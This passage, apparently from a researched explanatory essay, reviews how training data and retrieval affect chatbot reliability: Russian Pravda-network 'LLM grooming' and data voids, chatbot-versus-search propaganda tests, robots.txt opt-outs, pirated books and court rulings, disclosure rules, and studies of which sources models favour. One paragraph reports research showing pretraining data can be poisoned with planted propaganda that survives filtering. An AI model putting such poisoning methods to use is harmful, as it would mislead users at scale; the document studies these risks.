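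However, the pooled articles did worst on the study's measure of accuracy, which was agreement with Wikipedia. That measure favors models that retrieve from Wikipedia, and it is a debatable standard for territorial disputes. The finding that the same model can assign a territory to different countries, depending on which country's press articles it was just given, is easier to accept.

### Flooding the web on purpose

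The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The American Sunlight Project estimates that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Researchers call the suspected tactic of publishing material to influence large language models (LLMs) "LLM grooming".

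Government propaganda could influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer might collect the pages for pretraining, or the chatbot might find them through a web search when someone asks a question. News coverage has often confused the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline but quotes a NewsGuard statement about "retrieved data". The difference matters because a search company can stop showing a page within days, while a claim learned in training may remain until someone retrains the model.

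*LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025) disputes that grooming explains the results. It tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, repeating each question from Britain and Switzerland for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, and only four of those used the links to support a falsehood.

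Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except unreliable pages. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

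Their own test was small, took place on a single day and used only English. It also can't rule out grooming, because someone could deliberately create the only pages that fill a data void. Lawfare treats the two explanations as compatible. The test does suggest that, for current events, Pravda pages reach users mostly through search, and mostly when little else is available.

Planted text could still influence models through training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that such text can survive data filtering and shift small models, although later training removed most of the effect in the larger ones. No comparable evidence shows that the Pravda network has changed a commercial model through training. Waight and colleagues expect influence to be greatest when an institution publishes a great deal in consistent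 wording, in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. These conditions favour China's scripted news over a flood of English pages.

### How chatbots did against search engines

People encountered propaganda before chatbots existed, so a fair test compares chatbots with the search engines people would otherwise have used. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes such a test, which the American public radio network ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that had circulated since December 2025 in support of Russia, China or Iran. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. They put all 30 questions, in English, to six chatbots with web access and to four search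 engines.

The chatbots debunked the story in about three quarters of their answers. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the number of complete failures.

| What users saw | Number checked | Failed to challenge the story |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| First pages of search results | 120 | 18 (15%) |

A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The chatbots did better than the search engines despite this generous scoring. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the ordinary links, although Google's were mostly right and Bing's mostly wrong.

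An answer that was not a complete failure could still mislead. When asked about a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did Meta AI warn that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunking the claim, but it also did not check every sentence in the answers it did count.

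Google objected that the questions were rare and not typical of normal use. If so, ordinary users would see these falsehoods less often than the testers did. The test was also small: its 180 answers covered only 15 stories.

These results do not contradict those of Waight and colleagues. NPR tested specific false claims in English that NewsGuard had already investigated, while the *Nature* paper measured how favourably models describe rulers in different languages. The stories were also only months old, so the chatbots probably relied more on searching than on their training.

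Fact-checking helps models reject false stories. In separate research that Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may have chosen easier stories, so their work may not explain all of the difference.

The language of the question may also matter. When asked in English about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT responded that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. NewsGuard found that when DeepSeek was asked in Mandarin how many people had signed, it cited Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, to support a false figure. Because these were different chatbots, this example can't separate the effect of the language from that of the model.

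### Leaving the propaganda out

A developer can try to remove state propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model meant to serve European languages more equally. The company blocked websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, in every language. It also filtered Russian text by topic. The developers argue that Russian law suppresses every view except the state's on some subjects, so most Russian-language pages on those subjects will repeat the official position whatever their writers believe. Agreement among these pages is therefore weak evidence that the position is true.

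One objection to filtering out propaganda is that someone has to decide what counts as propaganda, which is an editorial choice. The sanctions list leaves that choice to governments. A filter that looks only at language and topic would discard RT's articles, but also those of Meduza, whose exiled journalists report in Russian on subjects the Kremlin censors. Blocking specific websites would keep Meduza's articles but miss propaganda copied elsewhere, which made up most of what Waight and colleagues found in the Chinese corpus.

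Removing propaganda may not make a model better at resisting it. *Friend or Foe* (2026) compared open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian. When asked in Russian about Russian disinformation, a model adapted for Ukrainian resisted it least and one adapted for Russian rejected it most firmly. The comparison shows that whether a model was adapted for Ukrainian or Russian is a poor guide to how it will answer, but does not isolate the effect of filtering.

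Using unfiltered data is also an editorial choice, because censors and publishers have already shaped what a crawler can collect. Most developers filter their data, and few explain how. Meta told NPR that it filters its training data but did not give its criteria. Tilde has published its reasons for treating Russian text differently.

A less drastic option is to keep the text and label its source during training, as Gao and colleagues did with web domains. A model might then learn what state outlets claim without treating those claims as ordinary web text. Their experiments did not test this with propaganda, and a domain label would not identify a government script copied onto someone's blog.

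## Does it matter if training data were taken without permission or kept secret?

Text can be missing from a crawl because of censorship or because publishers refuse to let AI companies use it. These refusals are partly why independent public broadcasters have nearly disappeared from Common Crawl while government-controlled outlets remain.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, and it later bought printed books in bulk and scanned them. An author has good reason to care which method the company used for her book. But the words are the same either way, so a model that trains on them will learn the same things.

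Permission can still affect reliability indirectly. It changes which documents developers can use, and developers who fear lawsuits have a reason to hide what they used.

### What is left when publishers refuse

Site owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away, and reputable news sites do so far more often than sites that spread falsehoods. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites, using lists from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023.

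Suppose 80 of every 100 news pages in a crawl come from reputable sites and 20 from misinformation sites, and a developer drops every site that refuses any AI crawler. If the dropped sites are of average size, about 32 reputable pages and 18 misinformation pages remain, so misinformation's share of the news pages rises from 20% to 36%.

That is close to the worst case, because many sites refuse some crawlers but admit others, and a developer can buy a licence from a newspaper or filter out known misinformation sites. Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured what the sites permit but did not test whether any model had become less accurate.

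Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained models for *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl, and removed every site that was refusing AI crawlers in January 2025, which reduced the number of tokens by 8%. The removal also lowered the share of news articles and of pages on science and technology, and raised the share of personal blogs.

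They then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full collection and another on the reduced one. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first averaged 42.5 and the second 42.8. A third model, whose training data also left out text from 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6.

These averages are weak evidence that nothing was lost. The second model's small lead came from one test about ambiguous pronouns, and it was 0.3 points behind on the other nine. The models were also so small that they scored about 20% on one five-option test, the same as guessing.

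More specific tests did show losses. The model trained on the reduced collection was worse with facts from tables and lists, and worse at rejecting statements altered to mislead it. Fan and colleagues suspect that the second weakness comes from the missing newspapers. They also tested medical knowledge by training a model on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, then on another 100 billion with or without medical pages from publishers that had refused permission. Including those pages raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter version of the experiment, the pages made little difference.

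A refusal also does not remove a publisher's words from the web. The share of documents containing a long run of identical words from *New York Times* pages was 0.354% in the full collection and 0.267% in the reduced one. The remaining matches were often there because another site had republished the article. A model can learn a *Times* story from a copy that may lack the newspaper's later corrections.

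### What pirated books add

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of pirated books on commercial models. It examines Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that circulated among AI developers. The sample had 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. Jia and Nagaraj took up to 100 short passages from each book, each with one name, then hid the name and asked six models to supply it. In a passage from Rick Riordan's *The Lightning Thief*, for example, the missing name was Grover.

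Simply comparing the two groups of books could mislead, because pirates may prefer books that people also discuss online. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication dates. Books3 is full of titles from the early 2010s and has few from after 2018, so a book's year helps predict whether it is in the collection. Suppose that books from one year are 30 percentage points more likely to be in Books3 than books from another, and that models score 0.9 points higher on them. If the year matters only because of Books3, the effect of including a book is 0.9 / 0.3, or 3 points. (These figures are invented, but the calculation follows the same logic.)

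| Model | Gain from inclusion in Books3, relative to the model's average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1, larger version | 8.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | None detected |

The gains are smaller than the percentages make them look. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gain was 2.8 percentage points on an average score of about 12%. Gains were bigger for less popular books, probably because a model can learn about a famous novel from reviews, summaries and quotations.

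The assumption about publication years may not hold. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, so it would probably have done worse on books from 2022 even without Books3. The study could also understate the effect of Books3. Jia and Nagaraj got the text of their books from Library Genesis, another pirate library, and if developers had trained on that library too, some of the comparison books were in the training data.

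Sag makes a more basic objection in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*. Filling in a missing name tests whether a model remembers a particular book, and Sag argues that this reveals almost nothing about how well it summarises, reasons or follows instructions. He is right that "performance" is too broad a word for what the study measured. But someone who asks a model about a little-known book depends on this kind of memory. For that reader, the low scores matter more than the gains, because no model averaged more than 17%, so the models got most of the names wrong even with access to the full text.

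### Models trained on openly licensed text

A developer can avoid the dispute by using only works that are out of copyright or whose owners allow anyone to copy, change and share them. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates and American books from before 1929. They used it to train Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters.

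After 1 trillion tokens, Comma beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It did well on academic knowledge and very well on code. It was weaker on two tests of everyday common sense. At least one of these favors models trained on personal blogs and text about hobbies and sport, which are scarce in the collection. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size, scored higher on most tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of licensing.

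The supply of open text could become a limit. When Kandpal and colleagues doubled the training to 2 trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training models of the same design, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on nine collections. Two of the openly licensed collections, Comma's training data and the English part of *Common Corpus* (2025), did worse than the curated web collections at every model size. A third, MixtureVitae, ranked near the bottom with the smallest models but came close to FineWeb-Edu with the largest. Its gains came almost entirely from two tests that favour material resembling instructions and worked reasoning. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone does not predict how good a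 model will be.

Legal caution can change what a model knows. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) describes removing English Wikipedia articles about living people, films and sporting events, partly so that models would memorise fewer facts about people who might object to errors. A model trained this way has less information to draw on when someone asks about a serving politician. Old books bring a different problem, since many published before 1929 contain the medicine and racial attitudes of their time. The benchmarks in these studies mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and code, so they would not show whether open text makes a model less prejudiced.

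An open licence doesn't prove that the writer consented. People repost other people's work under licences they have no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They left out some popular sources for this reason, and they note that Common Corpus does not keep full licence information for every document. They also excluded text written by language models, because it is unclear whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. MixtureVitae includes a good deal of text written by openly licensed models, though the people whose writing trained those models may never have agreed to its use.

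### What the courts have decided

American copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as "fair use". In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that it was fair use to train a language model on books and to scan books that the company had bought, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to retrain or withdraw a model, so it did not directly change the answers that users get.

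The same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, although the company had trained on pirated books. His reason was that the authors had not shown enough harm to the market for their work, but he wrote that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. Neither judge had to decide whether the books made the models more accurate.

European courts have considered whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it had learned from. If more courts follow Munich, developers will have a stronger reason to reduce memorisation, which could leave models knowing less. In experiments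 by Fan and colleagues, a model trained without sites that refused crawlers reproduced less *New York Times* text, but it also answered fewer questions about the newspaper's articles correctly (27.5%, compared with 28.9% for the model trained with those sites).

### Why developers keep quiet

Lawsuits also affect what the public learns about training data. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, point out that a company may make a lawsuit more likely by naming its datasets. They suggest protecting developers who give this information to regulators and the public. Openness has caused problems even for non-commercial projects. Kandpal and colleagues note that the Pile, a well-known open training collection that included Books3, received copyright takedown notices. Keeping a collection secret does not prevent lawsuits, though.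 Jia and Nagaraj recount that the Authors Guild, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, argued that the books in an undisclosed collection called Books2 came from a pirate library, based partly on the collection's size.

Training data that a company keeps secret can still become known. Much of what is known about Anthropic's pirated library came out because authors sued. Outsiders can also test a model for signs that it has seen a text. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) asked models to pick out genuine passages from paraphrases, using 34 books published by O'Reilly Media. For passages behind a paywall, GPT-4o's results separated books it could have trained on from newer ones with a score of 82%, where 50% would be chance. The much smaller GPT-4o Mini showed no sign of knowing the books. The sample is small, and Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers,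 founded the publisher, so the team had an interest in the result. Even so, such a test can reveal something that a company has chosen not to publish. It works best for distinctive wording and would be of little use for a date that appears on thousands of pages.

### What developers must now disclose

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 follows the European Commission's template, which covers licences, crawling, user data, opt-outs, the approximate amounts of data, the main public datasets and text generated by other models. The template requires a list of the top 10% of crawled domains by volume, or a shorter list from small companies.

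A California law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that offer generative AI to the public there to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, when the developer collected them, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. It does not have to list individual documents.

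The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is voluntary and broader. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models behave and how people use them. In the 2025 edition, the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had revised many criteria, so the fall does not necessarily mean that companies withdrew information they had published. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

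Developers vary widely in what they have published. The Allen Institute released the Olmo 3 corpus itself, and Kandpal and colleagues released both their collection and the filtered version that trained Comma. Anthropic's summary, by contrast, gives a figure of more than 10 trillion tokens. That is the top range on the European form, so a corpus of 11 trillion tokens would get the same entry as one of 60 trillion.

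### What a list of websites would tell a reader

Suppose a model answers that the University of Pennsylvania was founded in 1740, and the model's developer has published a list of the domains that supplied the most text, which includes upenn.edu. That domain hosts the university's history page, which gives 1740, but also Friedman's essay, which starts with Franklin's proposal of 1749, so the domain's presence on the list is compatible with either date.

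The list, like a search of Common Crawl, cannot show that a page survived the filters or affected the answer. If upenn.edu were missing from the list, the reader would learn little more, since a domain below the threshold may still have supplied hundreds of pages, and other sites may have copied them. Dataset sizes are even less useful, because a page of 1,000 words is only about one part in eight billion of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

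Some other items on the forms are more useful to an ordinary reader. If data collection ended in March, an answer about an event in May that draws on training data alone cannot be based on reports of that event. If a developer reports almost no text in Khmer, a Khmer speaker has reason to be cautious. Such details are reasons to trust a model less on a whole class of questions, but they cannot establish whether a particular answer is right.

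Disclosing training data helps researchers more than readers, provided the disclosure includes the documents themselves. The measurements of political slant and government scripts in earlier sections relied on corpora that anyone could download, and a list of domains would have missed most of the copied Chinese propaganda. A high transparency score can't replace this kind of research because it measures disclosure, not accuracy.

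### Who gets the credit

An answer can be accurate and lawful and still use someone's idea without crediting them. In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a scholar who gives a chatbot some fragments of an argument and gets back a polished paragraph. She recognises it as what she was trying to say and puts it in her essay. The paragraph closely follows a forgotten paper, "Smith (1975)", which she has never read and doesn't cite because the model didn't mention it.

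In ordinary plagiarism, the plagiarist gets credit she has not earned, and the original author loses credit she deserves. If the scholar declares that a chatbot wrote the paragraph, she avoids the first wrong, but Smith still gets no credit. Earp and colleagues call this a "perpetratorless crime" because the scholar acted in good faith and a model cannot bear moral blame.

Their argument depends on Smith's paper having influenced the paragraph. If the paper is obscure, it is quite possible that the model would have produced the same idea without it. Earp and colleagues accept this and rank works by how likely they are to have influenced a matching passage. The Bible appears so often in training data that its influence is almost certain. A paper well known in a small field probably made some difference, while the match with Smith's paper may be a coincidence. Current methods cannot reliably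 trace an answer to the documents that caused it, so nobody could determine whether Smith's paper influenced the paragraph.

*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) goes further and expects much of the recent scientific literature to contain automated plagiarism. Its evidence is that many papers now include text written with models. This makes some uncredited borrowing likely, but it does not show how often the borrowed idea came from an identifiable person rather than from common knowledge in the field.

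Berry (2025) argues in *Provenance Anxiety* that scholars have always worked from half-remembered reading and conversation, that complete attribution was never possible, and that language models merely expose this. Earp and colleagues anticipate part of this objection with the example of a senior colleague who passes on Smith's idea after forgetting where he read it. They grant that Smith loses credit there too, but say that language models do this on a larger scale and that the colleague, unlike a model, can take some of the blame. Berry makes a good case against the ideal of a complete record, but losing much more of the record could still do harm.

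The physics blog post *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (4 gravitons, 2025) argues that citations mostly record who published an idea first, not where a writer got it. Physicists call a theory Yang-Mills because Yang and Mills published it, although Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and Yang may have known of his work. By that convention, the scholar should cite Smith whether or not the model trained on Smith's paper. The scholar can find the paper by searching the literature for the idea, without tracing the model's sources.

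There is less dispute about who should do that work. In a letter to *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which they summarise in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, Radu and Rocher (2026) argue that researchers who use generated text remain responsible for every claim in it. Crediting sources automatically would be harder. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests dividing credit for a fact among its sources in proportion to what each contributed, but this requires a record of those contributions, and the paper describes training datasets as, in practice, "lost to citation".

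The missing name can also make the essay less reliable. In Earp and colleagues' story, García (1978) later finds a subtle error in Smith's argument, and Müller (1981) repairs it. A reader who sees Smith's name can look up who cited her and find both papers. The scholar using the chatbot's paragraph has no name to search for and only has Smith's original argument, possibly with the error.

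## What changes when a system looks up sources instead of answering from memory?

If the chatbot had searched the literature before writing its paragraph, the scholar might have seen Smith's name and gone on to find García and Müller. Retrieval can restore some of the source information that training discards, because the retrieved documents have addresses and often named authors, and the reader can open them. It can also supply pages published the same day. But the model still learned from unlabelled web pages, and the reader rarely sees the choices it makes about the retrieved documents.

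### A list of pages or a finished answer

A search engine favours some documents over others by ranking them, but the reader still decides which to believe. A model that writes an answer makes that decision for the reader. Shah and Bender objected to this in *Situating Search* (2022), when people at Google were proposing search systems that would answer questions as an expert does.

They imagine a tenant who asks who can help prevent an eviction. The relevant websites belong to governments, charities and predatory organisations. A list of results lets the tenant see these different kinds of organisation, while a paragraph that blends several sites, or relies on one, hides the choice. The publisher's name can matter even for a telephone number. The University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022) describes a friend of Bender's who waited a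 long time on hold to reach a nurse, who couldn't help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan. Bender says a page of links would have made the different plans easy to spot.

Giving a direct answer can also mean accepting a bad question. In 2021, Google answered "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (Shah and Bender, 2024) describes a more dangerous case from the same year, in which Google's summary of advice on seizures repeated a list from a University of Utah page but left out the words "Do not" above it. Google had extracted that text rather than generating it, so the problem of separating words from their context is older than chatbots. Shah and Bender conclude that a little "friction", or effort, is useful because it gives people a chance to learn about a subject and question what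 they find.

Most people, though, put in little effort. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and compared results pages with and without an AI Overview, the generated summary Google puts at the top of many pages.

| What the user did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
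|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Even without a summary, people clicked a result on only 15% of visits, so they must have carefully compared several pages even less often. The study can't show that the summaries caused the drop in clicks, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the question's length and form.

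People who search without clicking on a result may still be searching carefully. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test of a new ranking model in which clicks rose while the estimated number of searches that succeeded without a click fell. Someone who looks up Penn's founding date may see "1740" beside the university's web address and "1749" beside another, and learn that the sources disagree. A single generated answer can take away even this small chance to compare sources.

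*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites two randomised experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people spent on a task. People did about as well as with ordinary search when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. Some users find nothing with ordinary search. In a study of 89 adults that Shah and Bender describe, a third of those with low health literacy found a suitable clinical trial with a conversational agent's help, and none did with the search engine alone. How much a reader loses by not comparing sources therefore depends on how well the system compares them.

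### From the question to the search results

A typical system turns the question into a search query, runs the search, selects some of the results, processes their text, writes an answer and attaches citations. Different products combine or repeat these steps, and what a model learned in training can affect each one.

The sources a model finds depend on the query it writes. Shah and Bender have fewer objections to a model that only rewords queries, because the reader still sees the documents. In a chatbot, the reader may see neither the query nor most of the results. A model that already gives 1740 a high probability as Penn's founding date might search for "University of Pennsylvania founded 1740" and find pages that mostly agree. A search for "why did Penn change its founding date" would be more likely to turn up Gladney's account of the 1899 vote. The language of the query matters too,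 since an English query about Serbia will mainly find what people have written about Serbia in English.

The search engine then applies its own ranking. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries. Compared with ordinary search results, AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to small ones. They also cited more sources that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low in credibility and fewer that it rates high. The study examined the links in finished answers, so it can't separate the effect of the search from that of the model's later choices.

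Google also decides which questions get a generated answer. For an identical set of Covid queries, the share with an AI Overview rose from 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025, so the change came from Google rather than its users.

### Selecting an outlet by its name

A search usually returns more pages than the answer will use. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a publisher's name affects which ones a model selects. The study gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. If only the content mattered, each outlet would be chosen about half the time. Instead, the larger models strongly favoured certain outlets, and they mostly agreed on which ones.

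Some of these preferences are sensible. In a similar test with research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers, but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Others depend on superficial details. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons that gave its name, but in only 53% of those that gave its handle on X. An impostor could exploit this by choosing a name that resembles a trusted one.

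The team then used real news from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event. For each of 3,855 events, a model had to pick one of three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names in one version, showed them in another, and swapped them between articles in others. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and their choices shifted noticeably when the names were swapped. A right-leaning article was more likely to be picked when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name.

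Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference. More specific instructions worked better in a shopping task, where GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritise price, up from 48.4%. Asking for original documents might similarly work better than asking for an unbiased answer, but the study didn't test this.

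The origin of the preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. Post-training seems to play a part, since two models built on the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences.

A librarian would also favour outlets with a good record, and Khan and colleagues don't say that models should stop doing so. It becomes a problem when a model gives more weight to the outlet's name than to the article's content. These preferences also don't predict what a finished product will cite. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews linked to fewer left-leaning sources than ordinary search results did, the opposite of what Khan's experiments would suggest.

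### Two copies against one government office

Documents in a model's input may contradict one another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models resolve such conflicts. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual, then asked each model which version was right.

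They measured the effect of the sources by comparing the model's probability for version A with and without them:

preference = P(A, sources shown) − P(A, no sources shown)

Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 50% without sources, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% removes any preference the model might have for the wording of version A.

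Overall, the models ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All of them gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one marked as having no source available.

Repetition reversed this order. The researchers paired one table from a government agency with a competing version from social media, which they presented in three ways. The last column shows the average change in the models' preference compared with when there was no extra support.

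| Support for the social media version | Version the models favoured | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, from two different users | Social media | 33.9 |
| One copy, naming both users | Government | 6.2 |
| Two copies, both from the same user | Social media | 30.0 |

Adding a second witness made little difference when the text appeared only once, but a second copy from the same person was enough to overturn the government's version. A careful reader should do the opposite, since a copy adds no independent evidence. The danger is realistic because a web search can easily return several sites carrying the same article, and the Pravda network republishes its material across many sites.

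Telling the models to consider each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Fine-tuning on examples with and without repeated tables worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect in a small Gemma 3 model from 33.2 points to 7.2 in the comparison between government and social media.

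Deleting duplicates would solve the problem in this experiment, but Schuster and colleagues point out that duplicates are harder to remove from real search results because copies may differ in wording. Their models also had to choose an answer without first working through the evidence in writing. When the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still gave it a low probability, even though nothing in the tables could settle the question.

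### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Models that reason at length before answering do better at only some of this. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) measured what they call media literacy. They used GPT-4o to write documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous rants. They labelled each document with a matching web address or "unknown", and told the models to discard untrustworthy sources.

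The table gives the failure rates of three models. The ranges cover different combinations of sources.

| Task | Counted as a failure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer when the only relevant source is untrustworthy | Giving an answer | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Choose between a reliable source and an unreliable one | Not giving the reliable source's answer | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
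| Summarise a subject from both | Including the unreliable source's information | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was good at settling contradictions, failing in at most 8% of cases for all but one combination of sources. But it almost never declined to answer when its only source was fan fiction. The worst summary results involved Reddit, where a detail may well be true, so those failures are less serious than those involving fan fiction. Another language model graded the summaries, which adds some uncertainty.

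All the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. In one summary task, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is "not a factual source", but its final text still mentioned the story's fictional "Climate Resilience Grant Program". In another test, two news articles gave different colours for Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini replied that it didn't know, and when the researchers asked it to elaborate, it described the Reuters article as more trustworthy. Ahdritz and Kleiman see a gap between identifying the more reliable source and acting on that judgement, though some readers would call Gemini's caution about the shirt reasonable.

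They suspect that the weakness comes from pretraining on documents without labels, and suggest trying models trained with web addresses, like those of Gao and colleagues. The models in all three studies of source preferences date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure rates may not apply to current products. The chatbots in NPR's July 2026 test rarely left a false story uncorrected, but corrections are easier to find for stories that fact-checkers have investigated than for obscure claims.

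### How much variety survives

A model can choose good sources and still reduce them to the same few points each time it writes. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this for 27 models. They asked about 155 topics in 200 different ways, with and without retrieval, and broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims. After grouping claims with the same meaning, they calculated

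diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. The result works like a count of distinct claims that gives less weight to rare ones. If answers about Penn's founding give 1740, 1749, 1751 and 1755 equally often, the score is 4. If 70% of them give 1740 and each of the other dates gets 10%, the score drops to about 2.6.

For comparison, the team applied the same measure to the top 40 or so web pages from a Google search on each topic. The pages averaged 3,110, about 19% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Across all the models, the estimated average was about 940 for answers from memory and 1,600 for answers with retrieval. Retrieval therefore increased variety, but the answers were still much less varied than the search results. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat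 the same material.

Retrieval helped most on topics from countries for which the search had found varied pages, including the United States. The team ran its searches from the United States, which may have favoured some countries. Without retrieval, models' claims matched English Wikipedia more closely than local-language Wikipedia for five of the eight countries tested, and local-language Wikipedia was never a significantly closer match.

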